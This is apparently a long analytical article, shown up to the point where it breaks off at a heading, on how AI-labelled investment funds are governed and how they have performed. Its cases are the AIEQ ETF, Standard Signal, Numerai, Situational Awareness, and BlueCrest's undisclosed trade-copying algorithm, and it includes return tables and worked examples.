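An exchange-traded fund (ETF) sells its shares to anyone through a stock exchange and publishes its returns, fees and holdings, so the public can check what an AI model bought and how it performed. By contrast, outsiders know the returns of Bridgewater's AI fund only through leaks. The AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) has traded since October 2017. Its model comes from EquBot, whose founders had the idea in a business school class at Berkeley.

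EquBot called AIEQ the world's first AI-powered ETF in its launch announcement, *AI Powered Equity ETF (AIEQ) Launches on NYSE Arca*. The model ran on IBM's Watson platform and processed more than a million filings, news articles and social media posts a day, covering about 6,000 US shares. Chida Khatua, EquBot's chief executive, compared it to an army of analysts working around the clock, "while removing human error and bias from the process." The announcement also included a risk warning, at the foot, that faulty models or data could lead the fund to buy at prices that were too high and sell at prices that were too low.

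### From recommendations to an index

EquBot was the fund's sub-adviser at launch, meaning the main adviser had hired it to help manage the money. According to Nasdaq's *Information Circular* (2017), the model ranked companies every day, picked 30 to 70 of them and recommended a weight for each. The main adviser, ETF Managers Group, then decided what to buy and sell. It expected to base those decisions "primarily" on the model, so it could still depart from the model's recommendations.

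In January 2024 the fund moved to another sponsor, Amplify, and became an index fund. EquBot's model now determines the contents of the AI Powered Equity Index, which another company, Solactive, calculates and maintains, and the fund copies the index. Amplify ETFs' *Summary Prospectus* (2024), written for the move, calls this a "passive" approach and says the fund does not try to beat the index.

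| | October 2017 | March 2023 | Since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | ETF Managers Group | ETF Managers Group | Amplify Investments |
| EquBot's role | Sub-adviser | Sub-adviser | Index provider |
| Stated approach | Active | Active | Passive |
| Model ranks companies | Daily | Daily | Monthly |
| Companies selected | 30–70 | 30–200 | 30–200 |
| Main warning about the model | Models and data may be wrong | Models and data may be wrong | The index may contain errors |

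Amplify writes in the prospectus that EquBot "does not make investment decisions, provide investment advice", or otherwise act as an adviser to the fund. EquBot once owed the fund an adviser's duties, but it now supplies a list of stocks as an index provider, so the description may well be legally accurate. Yet EquBot's model has more control over the fund's investments than before, because the fund's adviser used to be free to reject its picks and now has to follow them.

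The risk warnings changed too. ETF Managers Trust's *Semi-Annual Report* (2023) still had the original text about faulty models and data. Amplify's 2024 list of principal risks instead has a warning that EquBot does not guarantee the quality of its data or that the index will follow its own method, and that any errors in the index will probably pass into the fund. This covers a miscalculated index, but not the main danger of buying a fund like this, which is that the index is calculated correctly but its forecasts are bad.

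In mid-November 2026 the fund was still trading, with $110.8 million of assets, 161 holdings and the same 0.75% annual fee it had at launch. Amplify ETFs still names EquBot as the index provider and Watson as the platform. Outside databases can lag behind changes to a fund. In January 2026, two years after the switch, YCharts still described the fund as seeking capital appreciation from 30 to 70 companies.

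### What people can still change

Four business days before the last business day of each month, the model ranks a subset of the companies in a fund that covers the whole US stock market. EquBot then selects from the ranking. No company may exceed 10% of the index, no industry may exceed 25%, and at least 80% must be in shares. These limits are loose enough that the model can put ten times as much into one company as into another, or leave out whole industries. In November 2026, it had almost 9% of the fund in American Express.

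Amplify says in one sentence of its prospectus that the model predicts each company's price change over one month, and in the next that it looks for the greatest potential over twelve months. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so a buyer can't be sure what the model predicts.

A sub-adviser, Toroso Investments, does the trading. It belongs to Tidal Financial Group (the fund's website now names Tidal Investments). Toroso has discretion over execution, so it may hold a sample of the index instead of every share, and it may start trading before a monthly change takes effect and finish afterwards to avoid moving prices. Amplify states that the fund would not sell a share because of poor performance unless the share left the index. The prospectus names two portfolio managers as "primarily and jointly responsible" for daily management, one of whom is Toroso's head of trading, but it names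 nobody at EquBot, which supplies the picks.

According to Amplify ETFs' *Statement of Additional Information* (2024), the fund's trustees can close it at any time by written notice to shareholders, generally without a vote. This power does not help them stop a single bad pick while keeping the fund open.

### Returns against the S&P 500

AIEQ's former sponsor compared the fund with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The fund's returns below are after fees, while the index has no fees. The fund's figures up to 2023 come from its prospectus, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from YCharts, whose figures for earlier years differ from the prospectus by up to 0.6 percentage points.

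| Year | AIEQ | S&P 500 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | −7.3% | −4.4% | −2.9 |
| 2019 | 31.1% | 31.5% | −0.4 |
| 2020 | 25.4% | 18.4% | +7.0 |
| 2021 | 19.5% | 28.7% | −9.2 |
| 2022 | −31.6% | −18.1% | −13.5 |
| 2023 | 26.4% | 26.3% | +0.1 |
| 2024 | 12.5% | 25.0% | −12.5 |
| 2025 | 14.0% | 17.9% | −3.9 |

Compounding the published returns shows what $10,000 invested at launch, with dividends reinvested, would have become.

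| Date | AIEQ | S&P 500 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $15,800 | $15,600 | +$200 |
| March 2023 | $13,300 | $17,700 | −$4,400 |
| September 2024 | $17,300 | $25,400 | −$8,100 |
| End of 2025 | $20,900 | $30,600 | −$9,700 |
| August 2026 | $23,400 | $34,400 | −$11,000 |

After a very good 2020, the fund was slightly ahead of the market over its first three years. Nearly all of the shortfall came later. In the last row, AIEQ's 12.1% gain in 2026 through the end of August is calculated from Amplify's monthly returns, and the S&P 500's 12.3% gain comes from Amplify ETFs' *Market Commentary September 2026* (2026). If the S&P 500 figure leaves out dividends, the gap is a little wider. AIEQ then fell in September and October, which left the original $10,000 at about $22,500.

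The eight yearly differences average −4.4 points, but they vary so much that their t-statistic is about −1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 2. This record makes it unlikely that the model has a large advantage over the market, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model is worse than chance.

The fee explains little of the gap. Without it, the fund would have been worth roughly $1,300 more at the end of 2025, when the shortfall was $9,700. Trading costs, which the 0.75% fee excludes, may have mattered more. In the year to September 2023 the fund's turnover was 2,719%, so it replaced its whole portfolio about 27 times and kept a typical holding for two weeks. If replacing a holding cost just 0.1% of its value, trading would have cost the fund 2.7% that year, more than three times the fee. Turnover fell to 1,159% the following year, when the fund switched from daily to monthly changes,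 and YCharts listed it at 804% in January 2026. All of these turnover rates fit a one-month forecast much better than a twelve-month one.

Amplify ETFs' *Annual Shareholder Report* (2024) attributes the fund's shortfall that year to a selection method that "struggled to keep pace" with technology shares in the S&P 500. This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the model could have bought the same technology shares. The model's picks also gave the fund more energy shares than its benchmark.

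Since the switch, the fund has had a second benchmark, the AI Powered Equity Index. Over the latest year reported on Amplify's website, AIEQ returned 6.6% and the index 7.4%, a difference almost equal to the fee, so the traders are copying the model accurately. But this comparison doesn't measure whether the model's picks are good, because the index is made up of the same picks. If they lost half their value, the fund would too, and it would still match the index. The performance table on the website shows only this index, while the S&P 500 appears in the annual report.

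### Telling a bad model from a human override

AIEQ's largest holdings in March 2023 included First Republic, a California bank facing a run by its depositors. The fund owned 240,033 shares, worth $3.4 million at $14 each. The shares had traded at about $120 at the start of that month, when that many would have been worth about a quarter of the fund, well over the 10% cap that the model had at launch. The fund must therefore have bought most of them while the bank was collapsing. Regulators closed First Republic on 1 May.

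The model may have misclassified the fall in price as a bargain, or someone at ETF Managers Group may have bet on a rescue, or seen the model's recommendation and failed to stop it. The published holdings are consistent with all three explanations. To choose between them, a reader would need the model's daily recommendations alongside the adviser's trades, but the fund's reports gave only the holdings. The 2023 report listed the best and worst performers over six months in which AIEQ gained 1.3% and the S&P 500 gained 15.6%, but did not disclose whether or how often people had departed from the model's recommendations.

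The index has fixed part of this problem. If Tidal's traders ignored the model's picks now, anyone could see the fund's return diverge from the index's. But people at EquBot can also affect the result by retraining the model, changing which companies it ranks or editing the list before Solactive receives it. These changes would affect the fund and the index together, so no gap would appear. The prospectus has no information on who at EquBot may make them or whether the firm must announce a new version of the model.

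The way the fund picks stocks seems to have changed. In March 2023 its ten largest holdings included Affirm, Sunrun and GameStop, volatile companies of modest size. By November 2026 companies worth more than $10 billion made up 98.5% of the portfolio, and American Express, Caterpillar and Cintas were among the largest holdings. The model may have learned to pick large, steady companies, or EquBot's staff may have adjusted it to do so. Investors would need to know which happened to judge whether the losses of 2022 are any guide to the next downturn.

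### Other funds with an AI label

The fund in Alpha Architect's *DRAI Prospectus* divides the work differently. It plans to hold 10 to 20 other ETFs across asset classes "as dictated by" an AI program called the Draco Model. The sub-adviser also reviews the structure, costs and past returns of the ETFs the fund might buy. If the fund did badly, the model might have picked the wrong asset class, or the sub-adviser might have picked the wrong ETF within it. With this fund, an outsider could tell which by comparing each holding with other ETFs of the same type.

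Alpha Architect's *LIVR Prospectus* describes a fund that holds shares of large companies from around the world in roughly equal weights. The shares are chosen by a strategy from Intelligent Alpha, which the firm calls AI-powered. The fund in Alpha Architect's *NEWZ Prospectus* relies on AI from StockSnips that measures the sentiment of news about US companies. The fee is 0.65% after a discount. The two funds carry nearly the same label, although measuring sentiment is a much narrower task than choosing a portfolio.

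One fund's results can't show how AI-run funds perform in general. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has twice studied UCITS, the standard type of fund for ordinary investors in the EU. The first study, *Artificial intelligence in EU securities markets* (2023), found that a growing number of managers used AI in investment strategies, risk management and compliance, but few advertised it. According to the trade publication Investment Officer, fewer than 0.2% of UCITS had told the regulator that they used AI, and those funds did not outperform traditional ones.

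For the second study, ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), people read the passages where funds mentioned AI and sorted the funds into two groups. AFG, the French asset managers' association, describes the method in a slide presentation (2026). In an "AI-using" fund, AI contributes to the strategy, for example by helping the manager identify promising shares through machine learning. In an "AI-based" fund, AI primarily determines the strategy, for instance through a deep learning model that scores every stock. AIEQ would clearly be AI-based.

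The researchers found 145 funds that reported using AI or machine learning, which held 0.1% of all the money in UCITS. Only a few of them appeared to be AI-based, according to ESMA's *Webinar on artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025). The number of funds promoting AI peaked in 2023, and these funds did not perform significantly better or worse than others, according to a passage quoted in Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds*. Investors had recently been taking money out of them. Managers mostly used language models to support decisions that people made.

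Investors have also withdrawn money from AIEQ. It had about $111 million in both March 2023 and November 2026, although its returns in between would have turned that amount into nearly $190 million. Dividends account for a small part of the difference, and investors must have withdrawn most of the rest.

ESMA's result is the best available evidence against the idea that an AI label brings higher returns, but it depends on how funds describe themselves. A firm that sells to AI enthusiasts has a reason to mention even a minor use of machine learning. According to Investment Officer, professional firms may instead keep quiet about AI to protect their reputations. A quantitative fund that lets a model choose all its investments but never uses the term "AI" is counted as an ordinary fund. Both kinds of error make the two groups more alike than AI-run and human-run funds are, so a true difference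 in returns would be harder to find.

Closures can distort the comparison in the AI funds' favour. Suppose ten funds return 5% on average, and the three worst, which lost 5% on average, then close. A researcher who looks only at the survivors will calculate an average return of 9.3%. The number of AI funds has fallen from its peak, so some must have closed, merged or dropped the wording. A sound comparison has to include their returns up to the day they left. Funds that drop the wording are especially hard to classify, because their models may go on trading as before.

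AI-based funds' small numbers and short histories also make it hard to tell whether they outperform ordinary funds. Suppose 30 of them each have three years of returns, and their yearly results vary around those of ordinary funds by about seven percentage points, as AIEQ's have around the S&P 500. Even if the funds moved independently, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.7 points a year. A real advantage of one point a year, which would more than cover AIEQ's fee, would usually not be statistically significant. The true uncertainty is larger because funds that buy similar data and train similar models tend to do well and badly together.

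## Three hedge funds called AI funds in 2026 and who decides in each

The AI label is as ambiguous for hedge funds as it is for ETFs, and hedge funds publish far less about themselves. In 2026 reporters applied the label to three funds that divide authority over decisions very differently.

| | Standard Signal | Numerai | Situational Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "AI" refers to | A system that researches and trades | Models that predict share returns | Mainly the companies the fund bets on |
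| Who chooses the holdings | The system, by the company's account | A combined model and a portfolio program, both designed by staff | Leopold Aschenbrenner and his staff |
| Who can stop trading | Presumably the founder | Presumably Numerai's managers | Aschenbrenner and, in July 2026, his lenders |
| Reported size | Undisclosed | Over $900 million | About $10 billion after the July losses |

*Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers a study of 7,896 US hedge funds. The researchers counted a fund as "AI-driven" only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI to build predictions and trading signals. These funds beat the others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017, but had no statistically clear advantage afterwards. Standard Signal and Numerai would probably meet this definition, while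 a fund that merely buys AI shares probably would not. The definition does not distinguish a fund whose AI places every trade from one whose staff decide what to do with the AI's predictions.

### Standard Signal

Michael Royzen, who had co-founded the AI search company Phind, founded Standard Signal in New York in 2026. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator backs the company and hosts its launch post. In Y Combinator's *Standard Signal*, the company describes a hedge fund where AI does the research and makes the trades, "end-to-end, no human in the loop". It trains its own model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes and penalises it for bad ones. The company argues that a model can learn judgment this way because trading, like mathematics and code, can be scored objectively.

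Trading results are a much noisier signal than a proof checker's output, though, because good trades often lose money and bad ones often make it. A model that made even-money bets and was right 53% of the time would be valuable, but it would need about 1,100 independent bets before its results were two standard errors above chance. A model that learns from fewer outcomes will learn partly from luck.

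Standard Signal has published one performance figure, a Sharpe ratio above 3. It offers the full figures to qualified investors on request, so the public has only these answers:

| Question | Standard Signal's public answer |
|---|---|
| Live or simulated? | Live |
| Over what period? | "To date", with no starting date |
| With how much money? | None given |
| Before or after fees? | None given |
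| Who checked it? | Nobody named |
| Who can stop the system? | Nobody named, but limits outside the model constrain it |

The company was founded in 2026, so the record probably covers less than a year. If it covers three months, the t-statistic is only about 1.5, which could easily be due to luck. The missing capital figure matters because a program trading $100,000 hardly moves prices, but the same program trading $100 million might move them enough to lose much of its profit.

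The ratio is also surprising because the company says it makes "big, asymmetric bets" on changes that nobody else has priced in. Suppose each bet has a one-in-five chance of earning ten times the amount at risk and otherwise loses that amount. The average profit would be 1.2 times the stake, but results would vary so much that a fund would need about 120 independent bets a year to reach a Sharpe ratio of 3. Standard Signal may make that many, or the results of its early bets may have been unusually steady, and the number of trades would help an investor decide which.

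Tekedia Capital has invested in Standard Signal, according to *No human in the loop* (Knab, 2026). Tekedia may have seen more of the firm's record than the public has, but it profits if the firm succeeds, so it isn't an independent check on the returns. The Sharpe ratio in Knab's report is Standard Signal's own figure.

A registered adviser that advertised a gross Sharpe ratio on its own would not meet the conditions that SEC staff set in March 2025. However, the Marketing Rule applies only to advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be. A firm that advises only private funds, with less than $150 million in total, can generally avoid registration. A start-up of this kind may therefore have to disclose less to the public than Bridgewater would, although the law against misleading a fund's investors applies to both.

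Standard Signal says its infrastructure, rather than the model, enforces "hard risk limits", so the model should not be able to reinterpret them. The company doesn't publish the limits. Y Combinator lists a team of one, so Royzen presumably builds the model, sets its limits and decides when to shut it off, with no colleague to object if he loosens a limit after a good month or to act if something breaks while he is asleep. The system logs every decision, so a later review is possible, but the company names no one outside the firm who reads the logs.

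Standard Signal calls itself the first hedge fund to research and execute trades purely with AI. But Fortune (2020) had already profiled a manager named Flowers, who said his system analysed data, generated trading ideas and executed them without human control. By his account, an early version lost all of his and his partners' $1 million in about six months of 2017, and the system then returned about 60% in 2018. The narrower claim that Standard Signal is the first to do this with a modern language model might still be true.

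Royzen's company also argues that the largest firms remain sceptical of letting AI make trading decisions. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business, supports this. It describes large funds that use language models to read, flag and draft but keep people in charge of the trades. In one example, a Bridgewater system requires a portfolio manager to approve every trade it suggests. But Bridgewater tells clients that it uses AI tools directly for investment decisions in specific strategies. A single firm can use both arrangements, which is another reason to ask about the fund rather than the company.

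### Numerai

Numerai, which Richard Craib founded in San Francisco in 2015, gets many of its forecasts from outside data scientists. *Numerai Raises $30 Million to Scale Its AI-Powered Hedge Fund* describes how thousands of them download its anonymised financial data, build models and send back predictions. Numerai merges the predictions into a master model that drives the fund's portfolio.

The data omits company names, so a contributor can predict that one anonymous stock will beat another but can't decide that the fund should own Toyota. The anonymity also limits look-ahead leakage, because a language model can't easily use what it learned in training about 2020 if the data doesn't identify the company or the year.

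Many contributors stake Numerai's own crypto token on their predictions. If a prediction does well, the contributor earns more tokens, and if it does badly, Numerai destroys part of the stake. Numerai also weights predictions by stake in the combined model, so a prediction backed by 900 tokens counts nine times as much as one backed by 100. Staking discourages people from submitting hundreds of random models in the hope that one gets lucky. But the size of a stake depends on wealth as well as confidence, so a rich contributor with a mediocre model can outweigh a poor one with a good model.

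Combining predictions works because individual errors partly cancel. If each of N predictions has a correlation c with the actual returns, and any two predictions have a correlation ρ with each other, then their plain average has a correlation with returns of

c × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

If c is 0.02 and ρ is 0.25, the average of 100 predictions reaches 0.039, almost double what each achieves alone. Adding more predictions cannot raise this above c/√ρ, or 0.04, so new contributors help mainly if their predictions differ from the existing ones.

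Numerai now lets outside AI agents do research, build models and submit predictions by themselves, through an interface that has recorded more than 100,000 sessions, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*. If most of these agents run on the same few language models, their predictions may be similar. At a ρ of 0.81, combining even an unlimited number of predictions would raise the correlation only from 0.02 to 0.022.

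Another program turns the ranking of stocks into a portfolio. It decides how much of each stock to buy or sell short, weighing the predictions against trading costs and limits on exposure to any country, industry or the market as a whole. If the combined model ranks twenty banks highly, for example, the program may buy the best of them and bet against others, so that the fund profits from differences between banks rather than from a rise in bank stocks generally. Numerai's staff design this program, choose the data, define what counts as a good prediction and set the limits. They don't pick individual stocks, but they have much more control over investment decisions than the image of a crowd-run fund suggests. Hedgeweek reports that the firm also uses AI to improve its risk models and support portfolio construction, but doesn't report how often staff override the result.

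The contributors do not control the portfolio. In a month when clients lose money in the fund, a contributor may lose tokens, or gain some if their prediction was better than most.

Numerai's assets grew from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year, and it plans to close its flagship fund to new investors at $1 billion. This growth is weak evidence of good returns because J.P. Morgan Asset Management committed up to $500 million to the fund in August 2025 (Numerai, 2025). That money could account for the entire increase even if the fund had lost 10% over the year. Numerai (2025) also reports that the company was valued at $500 million after university endowments led a $30 million investment, but those investors bought shares in the company, not its fund.

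According to press reports from the time of J.P. Morgan's commitment, the fund lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024. An investor who held it through both years would have gained about 4% in total, less than cash would have earned. Hedgeweek's report on the growth in assets, which relies on a company announcement, includes no returns for 2025 or 2026.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a long 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, that artificial general intelligence could arrive much sooner than most people expected. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he then made the essay the investment thesis of a hedge fund of the same name. The fund buys companies that it expects to profit from AI, such as makers of memory chips and owners of data centres. Until July 2026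 it borrowed heavily to do so.

That month, shares in many of those companies fell steeply. The fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its stock portfolio to Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Citadel bought only the part that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses* relayed a similar Reuters account from people familiar with the matter, and Semafor confirmed the sale with its own sources.

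Borrowing can force such a sale. For example, a fund with $100 of its own money borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, and its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the position. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $360, the fund's own money shrinks to $60, and it must sell $60 of shares to get back to 20%. If its selling pushes the price down another 5%, it must sell $60 more. By then the fund has lost 55% of its money on a fall of less than 15% in the share price.

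Rival traders made this worse by working out what Aschenbrenner owned and betting against it, according to Journal reporting cited in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run in a letter to investors. Citadel paid more than 10% below market value, and Zuckerman and colleagues note that shares in the fund's portfolio rose after news of the sale broke.

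The fund reported very large gains for the first half of the year, so the effect of July is easy to underestimate. The August–September return in the table below is calculated from the other returns.

| Period in 2026 | Return | Value of $100 invested on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | +439% | $539 |
| July | −67% | $178 |
| August and September | about +6% | $189 |

These figures agree with an investor letter in which the Journal found a 65% loss after fees for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. But a client who joined on 1 July had $35 left of every $100 by the end of September. The figures don't cover October, when AI shares fell again.

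#### Separating the AI from the borrowing

*AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the fund it calls AI-driven pays $18 million a year for Claude, Anthropic's language model, down from an annual rate of $23 million at the end of October. The article describes Claude both as helping to pick stocks and as picking them, but only the first description fits what else is known about the fund. The bill is large for software, but it is less than 0.2% of the $10 billion that the fund reportedly had left after July. It pays for a lot of research but does not give Claude authority over investment decisions.

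Aschenbrenner wrote to investors, "I take full responsibility for these events", and attributed the summer's losses to borrowing. No public account describes Claude choosing a position, setting its size or deciding how much to borrow. Claude's research may have improved some trades and made others worse, but an outsider would need to know which trades the fund would have made without it to measure this.

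The effect of borrowing is easier to estimate. Roytburg, citing the Journal, reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, and that memory stocks and others fell by 30%. If the whole fund had borrowed that much, the fall would have wiped it out and left it in debt. A 67% loss instead fits a portfolio of about 2.2 times the fund's capital, so the reported ratio probably applied only to its public shares. Without borrowing, clients would have lost about 30%, so on this rough estimate borrowing accounts for more than half of the loss.

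Some of the rest came from bets against software companies such as Adobe, according to 金融界's *AI投资与软件股空头仓位双双失利 传对冲基金Situational Awareness清仓全部上市股票并寻求新融资* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. These bets might have cushioned a fall in AI shares, but they lost money at the same time. The fund's thesis about AI may still have been right. Duprey points out that the chipmaker SK Hynix's profits had risen 632% when its shares slumped. A fund with no debt could have waited to see whether share prices would recover, but this fund's lenders would not allow that.

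The lenders therefore had the power, in practice, to stop the fund, and they used it to protect their loans rather than its clients. Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and begun looking for an experienced chief risk officer, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). His new rule is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". A risk officer can enforce this only with the authority to overrule him. He expects to resume short selling one day and may borrow again at lower levels, and in November he was already exploring a return to leveraged trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

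#### What investors and the public could see

Clients received a letter dated 24 July, six days before the fund announced the sale. 金融界 reports that in the letter Aschenbrenner admitted the recent volatility had affected the fund, but called the fall the most attractive opportunity since early 2025. He may well have believed this, but a client deciding whether to stay needed to know how much further prices could drop before the lenders forced a sale.

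The fund's quarterly 13F reports gave outsiders a poor guide to its risks. The report for the end of March listed $13.68 billion of securities, with 73% of the total in the ten largest positions, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). Readers could see from this that the fund was concentrated. But $8.46 billion of the total was in put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Managers must report an option at the full value of the shares it covers, without its cost, strike price or expiry date. An option on $100 million of shares might have cost $2 million or $20 million, so readers could not tell how much the fund had spent on the puts or how long they would last.

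The next report covered holdings on 30 June but became public in mid-August, after the fund had sold most of the portfolio. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) therefore described positions that the fund had mostly sold. A report from Taiwan, *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026), says the reported total fell from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September. That decline reflects both sales and falling prices, so it doesn't measure the fund's losses.

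Even a same-day 13F would have left out the loans, the bets against software shares and any SK Hynix shares that the fund bought in Seoul. It would also have left out the fund's largest private investment, a stake in Anthropic, which did not list its shares until November. Roytburg reports that the fund kept that stake intact, but Dina (2026) reports a sale in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*. The fund most likely sold part of the stake, since Anthropic was still its largest private holding in the November letter.

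## BlueCrest: traders replaced by an algorithm without telling investors

Michael Platt founded the hedge fund firm BlueCrest Capital Management in 2000. Between 2012 and 2015, BlueCrest used a computer program to trade up to half of the fund's allocated capital without telling clients, who believed that its star traders were managing their money. Clients of Situational Awareness, by contrast, knew that Aschenbrenner was choosing their investments.

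The program, Rates Management Trading (RMT), copied the positions of some of the firm's own traders after a delay. It did not learn from data which trades would make money, so it was a replication algorithm rather than machine learning. Euromoney's *Sideways* nevertheless called it artificial intelligence. BlueCrest did not tell investors about software it relied on, while the advisers Delphia and Global Predictions later advertised AI that they could not show they had.

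BlueCrest's flagship client fund, BlueCrest Capital International (BCI), traded mainly bonds and interest rates. In October 2011 the firm launched a second fund, BSMA, which traded the money of BlueCrest's own partners and staff using much the same strategies. The SEC (2020) found that members of BlueCrest's governing body owned 93% of BSMA and decided which fund each trader worked for. Their stake in BSMA peaked at $1.79 billion, compared with about $619 million in BCI.

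Before the launch, hypothetical back-testing had shown that moving traders to BSMA, the staff fund, could hurt the returns of BCI, the client fund, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. BlueCrest still moved 28 traders from the client fund to the staff fund by the end of 2015, 17 of them in the first year, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They included about 48% of the best performers on the two main trading desks, according to Davis Polk's *Private Equity Regulatory Update* (2020), though the SEC's own announcement describes the share as "a majority". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) lists 26 new recruits to those desks who traded only for the client fund and 17 who traded only for the staff fund, but the SEC found that many of the most promising recruits went to the staff fund.

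### How RMT worked

When a trader left BCI, the fund needed something else to trade that trader's share of the capital. Large hedge funds allocate more capital than they have because their traders' bets partly offset each other. BlueCrest aimed to allocate $1.50 for every dollar in BCI, and RMT, which began trading in January 2012, helped it keep to that ratio. According to Davis Polk's account of the SEC's order, RMT's allocation ranged from $1.87 billion to $7.89 billion, or 17% to 52% of BCI's total. The SEC thought BlueCrest probably could not have moved so many traders out of BCI so quickly without RMT. Someone at BlueCrest described RMT internally as a tool to keep the client fund "alive with some risk in it".

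BlueCrest gave each trader a weight, usually between zero and two, that set how much of the trader's activity RMT would try to copy. A weight of 0.5 meant half. RMT then looked for a low-cost set of trades to approximate the resulting target portfolio, and staff reviewed its work and could intervene. Some of the copied traders had moved to BSMA, so the clients still depended on those traders' judgment, but RMT copied their trades late and only in part.

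RMT therefore had little decision authority. The traders it copied chose the positions, and BlueCrest's Executive Committee decided how much client capital RMT traded. Human review of individual trades could not protect clients from the committee's decision to allocate so much to RMT.

### Why a delayed copy earned less and swung more

RMT placed its trades at least one day after the traders placed theirs. A hypothetical example shows how this delay could reduce returns. Suppose a trader buys bonds on Monday at 100, and RMT buys the same bonds on Tuesday at 100.3. If the price rises, the trader sells on Thursday at 102 and RMT sells on Friday at 101.8. If bad news arrives on Thursday instead, the trader sells that day at 99.8, but RMT still holds the bonds on Friday, when the price is 98.5.

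| Illustrative result | Trader | Copy, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| The trade works | +$2.0 million | +$1.5 million |
| The trade fails | −$0.2 million | −$1.8 million |
| Average, if both are equally likely | +$0.9 million | −$0.15 million |
| Gap between the two results | $2.2 million | $3.3 million |

Buying late costs the copy some of its profit. Selling late does more damage, because traders limit their losses by getting out quickly and the copy can't. The copy's returns are therefore lower on average and more volatile, especially when markets move fast.

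A program that trades a day late also can't follow a position that a trader opens and closes within the day. RMT often excluded such trades, along with options, inflation trades and shares. If a trader bought bonds and used options to limit the possible loss, copying only the bonds would be riskier than the original trade. Faulty data fed into RMT sometimes caused further losses.

BlueCrest initially estimated that RMT would capture 70–80% of the copied traders' profits, according to Seward & Kissel. An internal report on RMT's first year found that the copying was at times equivalent to a three-day lag, and that each day of lag cost 8% of the profit. A three-day lag would therefore leave about 76% of the profit, which is within the original estimate, but delays sometimes reached four days. RMT also typically fell $25 million a month short of its own profit target, according to Debevoise's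 *Regulatory Risks for Not Disclosing Trading Algorithms* (2021). Over twelve months, that would total $300 million, or 4–16% of RMT's capital, depending on how much it had at the time.

In June 2013 the US Federal Reserve signalled that it would scale back its bond purchases, and bond yields jumped. BCI lost about $305.5 million that month, about $137 million of it through RMT. Euromoney quotes the SEC as finding that RMT's loss was larger than any other trading unit's "by several orders of magnitude". This can't be literally true of BCI if the FCA's figures are right. The rest of the fund lost $168 million, and if each other unit had lost less than a hundredth as much as RMT, it would have taken more than 120 losing units to reach that total.

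The staff fund, which included the executives' own money, cut its allocation to RMT by almost $3 billion the next month and stopped using it in August. BlueCrest had another reason to cut back in that fund, which had failed a test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. But the client fund kept using RMT and gave it more capital, and the executives did not tell clients about the cut or the increase.

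RMT generated positive returns for BCI overall, according to Seward & Kissel. The FCA puts its loss for the whole of 2013 at $4.3 million, so it must have earned back nearly all of June's loss in other months. The SEC criticized it for earning less than the traders it copied and for being more volatile.

### The incentive to automate

BlueCrest paid its live traders 15% to 18% of the profits they made, but nothing on the profits RMT made by copying them, according to Chief Investment Officer's *UK Hedge Fund Manager to Pay $170 Million to Settle SEC Charges*. The firm therefore kept more of any performance fee that RMT generated. The following illustrative example assumes that BCI charged a 20% performance fee, that BlueCrest paid its traders out of this fee at the lower rate of 15%, and that RMT earned three-quarters of what the traders would have earned.

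| Illustrative figures | Live traders | RMT |
|---|---|---|
| Trading profit | $100 million | $75 million |
| Performance fee (20%) | $20 million | $15 million |
| Traders' pay (15% of profit) | $15 million | $0 |
| Left for BlueCrest | $5 million | $15 million |
| Left for clients | $80 million | $60 million |

Clients end up with $20 million less and BlueCrest with $10 million more. If RMT earned only $25 million, BlueCrest would still make as much as it did with the traders, but the clients' share would fall to $20 million. The example leaves out management fees, the cost of running RMT and any losses elsewhere in the fund that would reduce the fee.

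Any manager that charges a performance fee and pays its traders a share of profits has a similar incentive to replace them with software, even if the software performs worse. Passing some of the savings on to investors through lower fees could reduce this conflict of interest.

BlueCrest's executives had a stronger incentive to move the traders to BSMA. If a trader made $10 million there, members of the Executive Committee owned about $9.3 million of it before paying the trader. The same profit in BCI would have earned the firm a $2 million fee at the assumed rate, also before the trader's pay. RMT probably benefited the executives mainly by letting BCI keep trading at its usual scale while people left, and only secondarily through its larger share of fees.

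### What investors and directors heard

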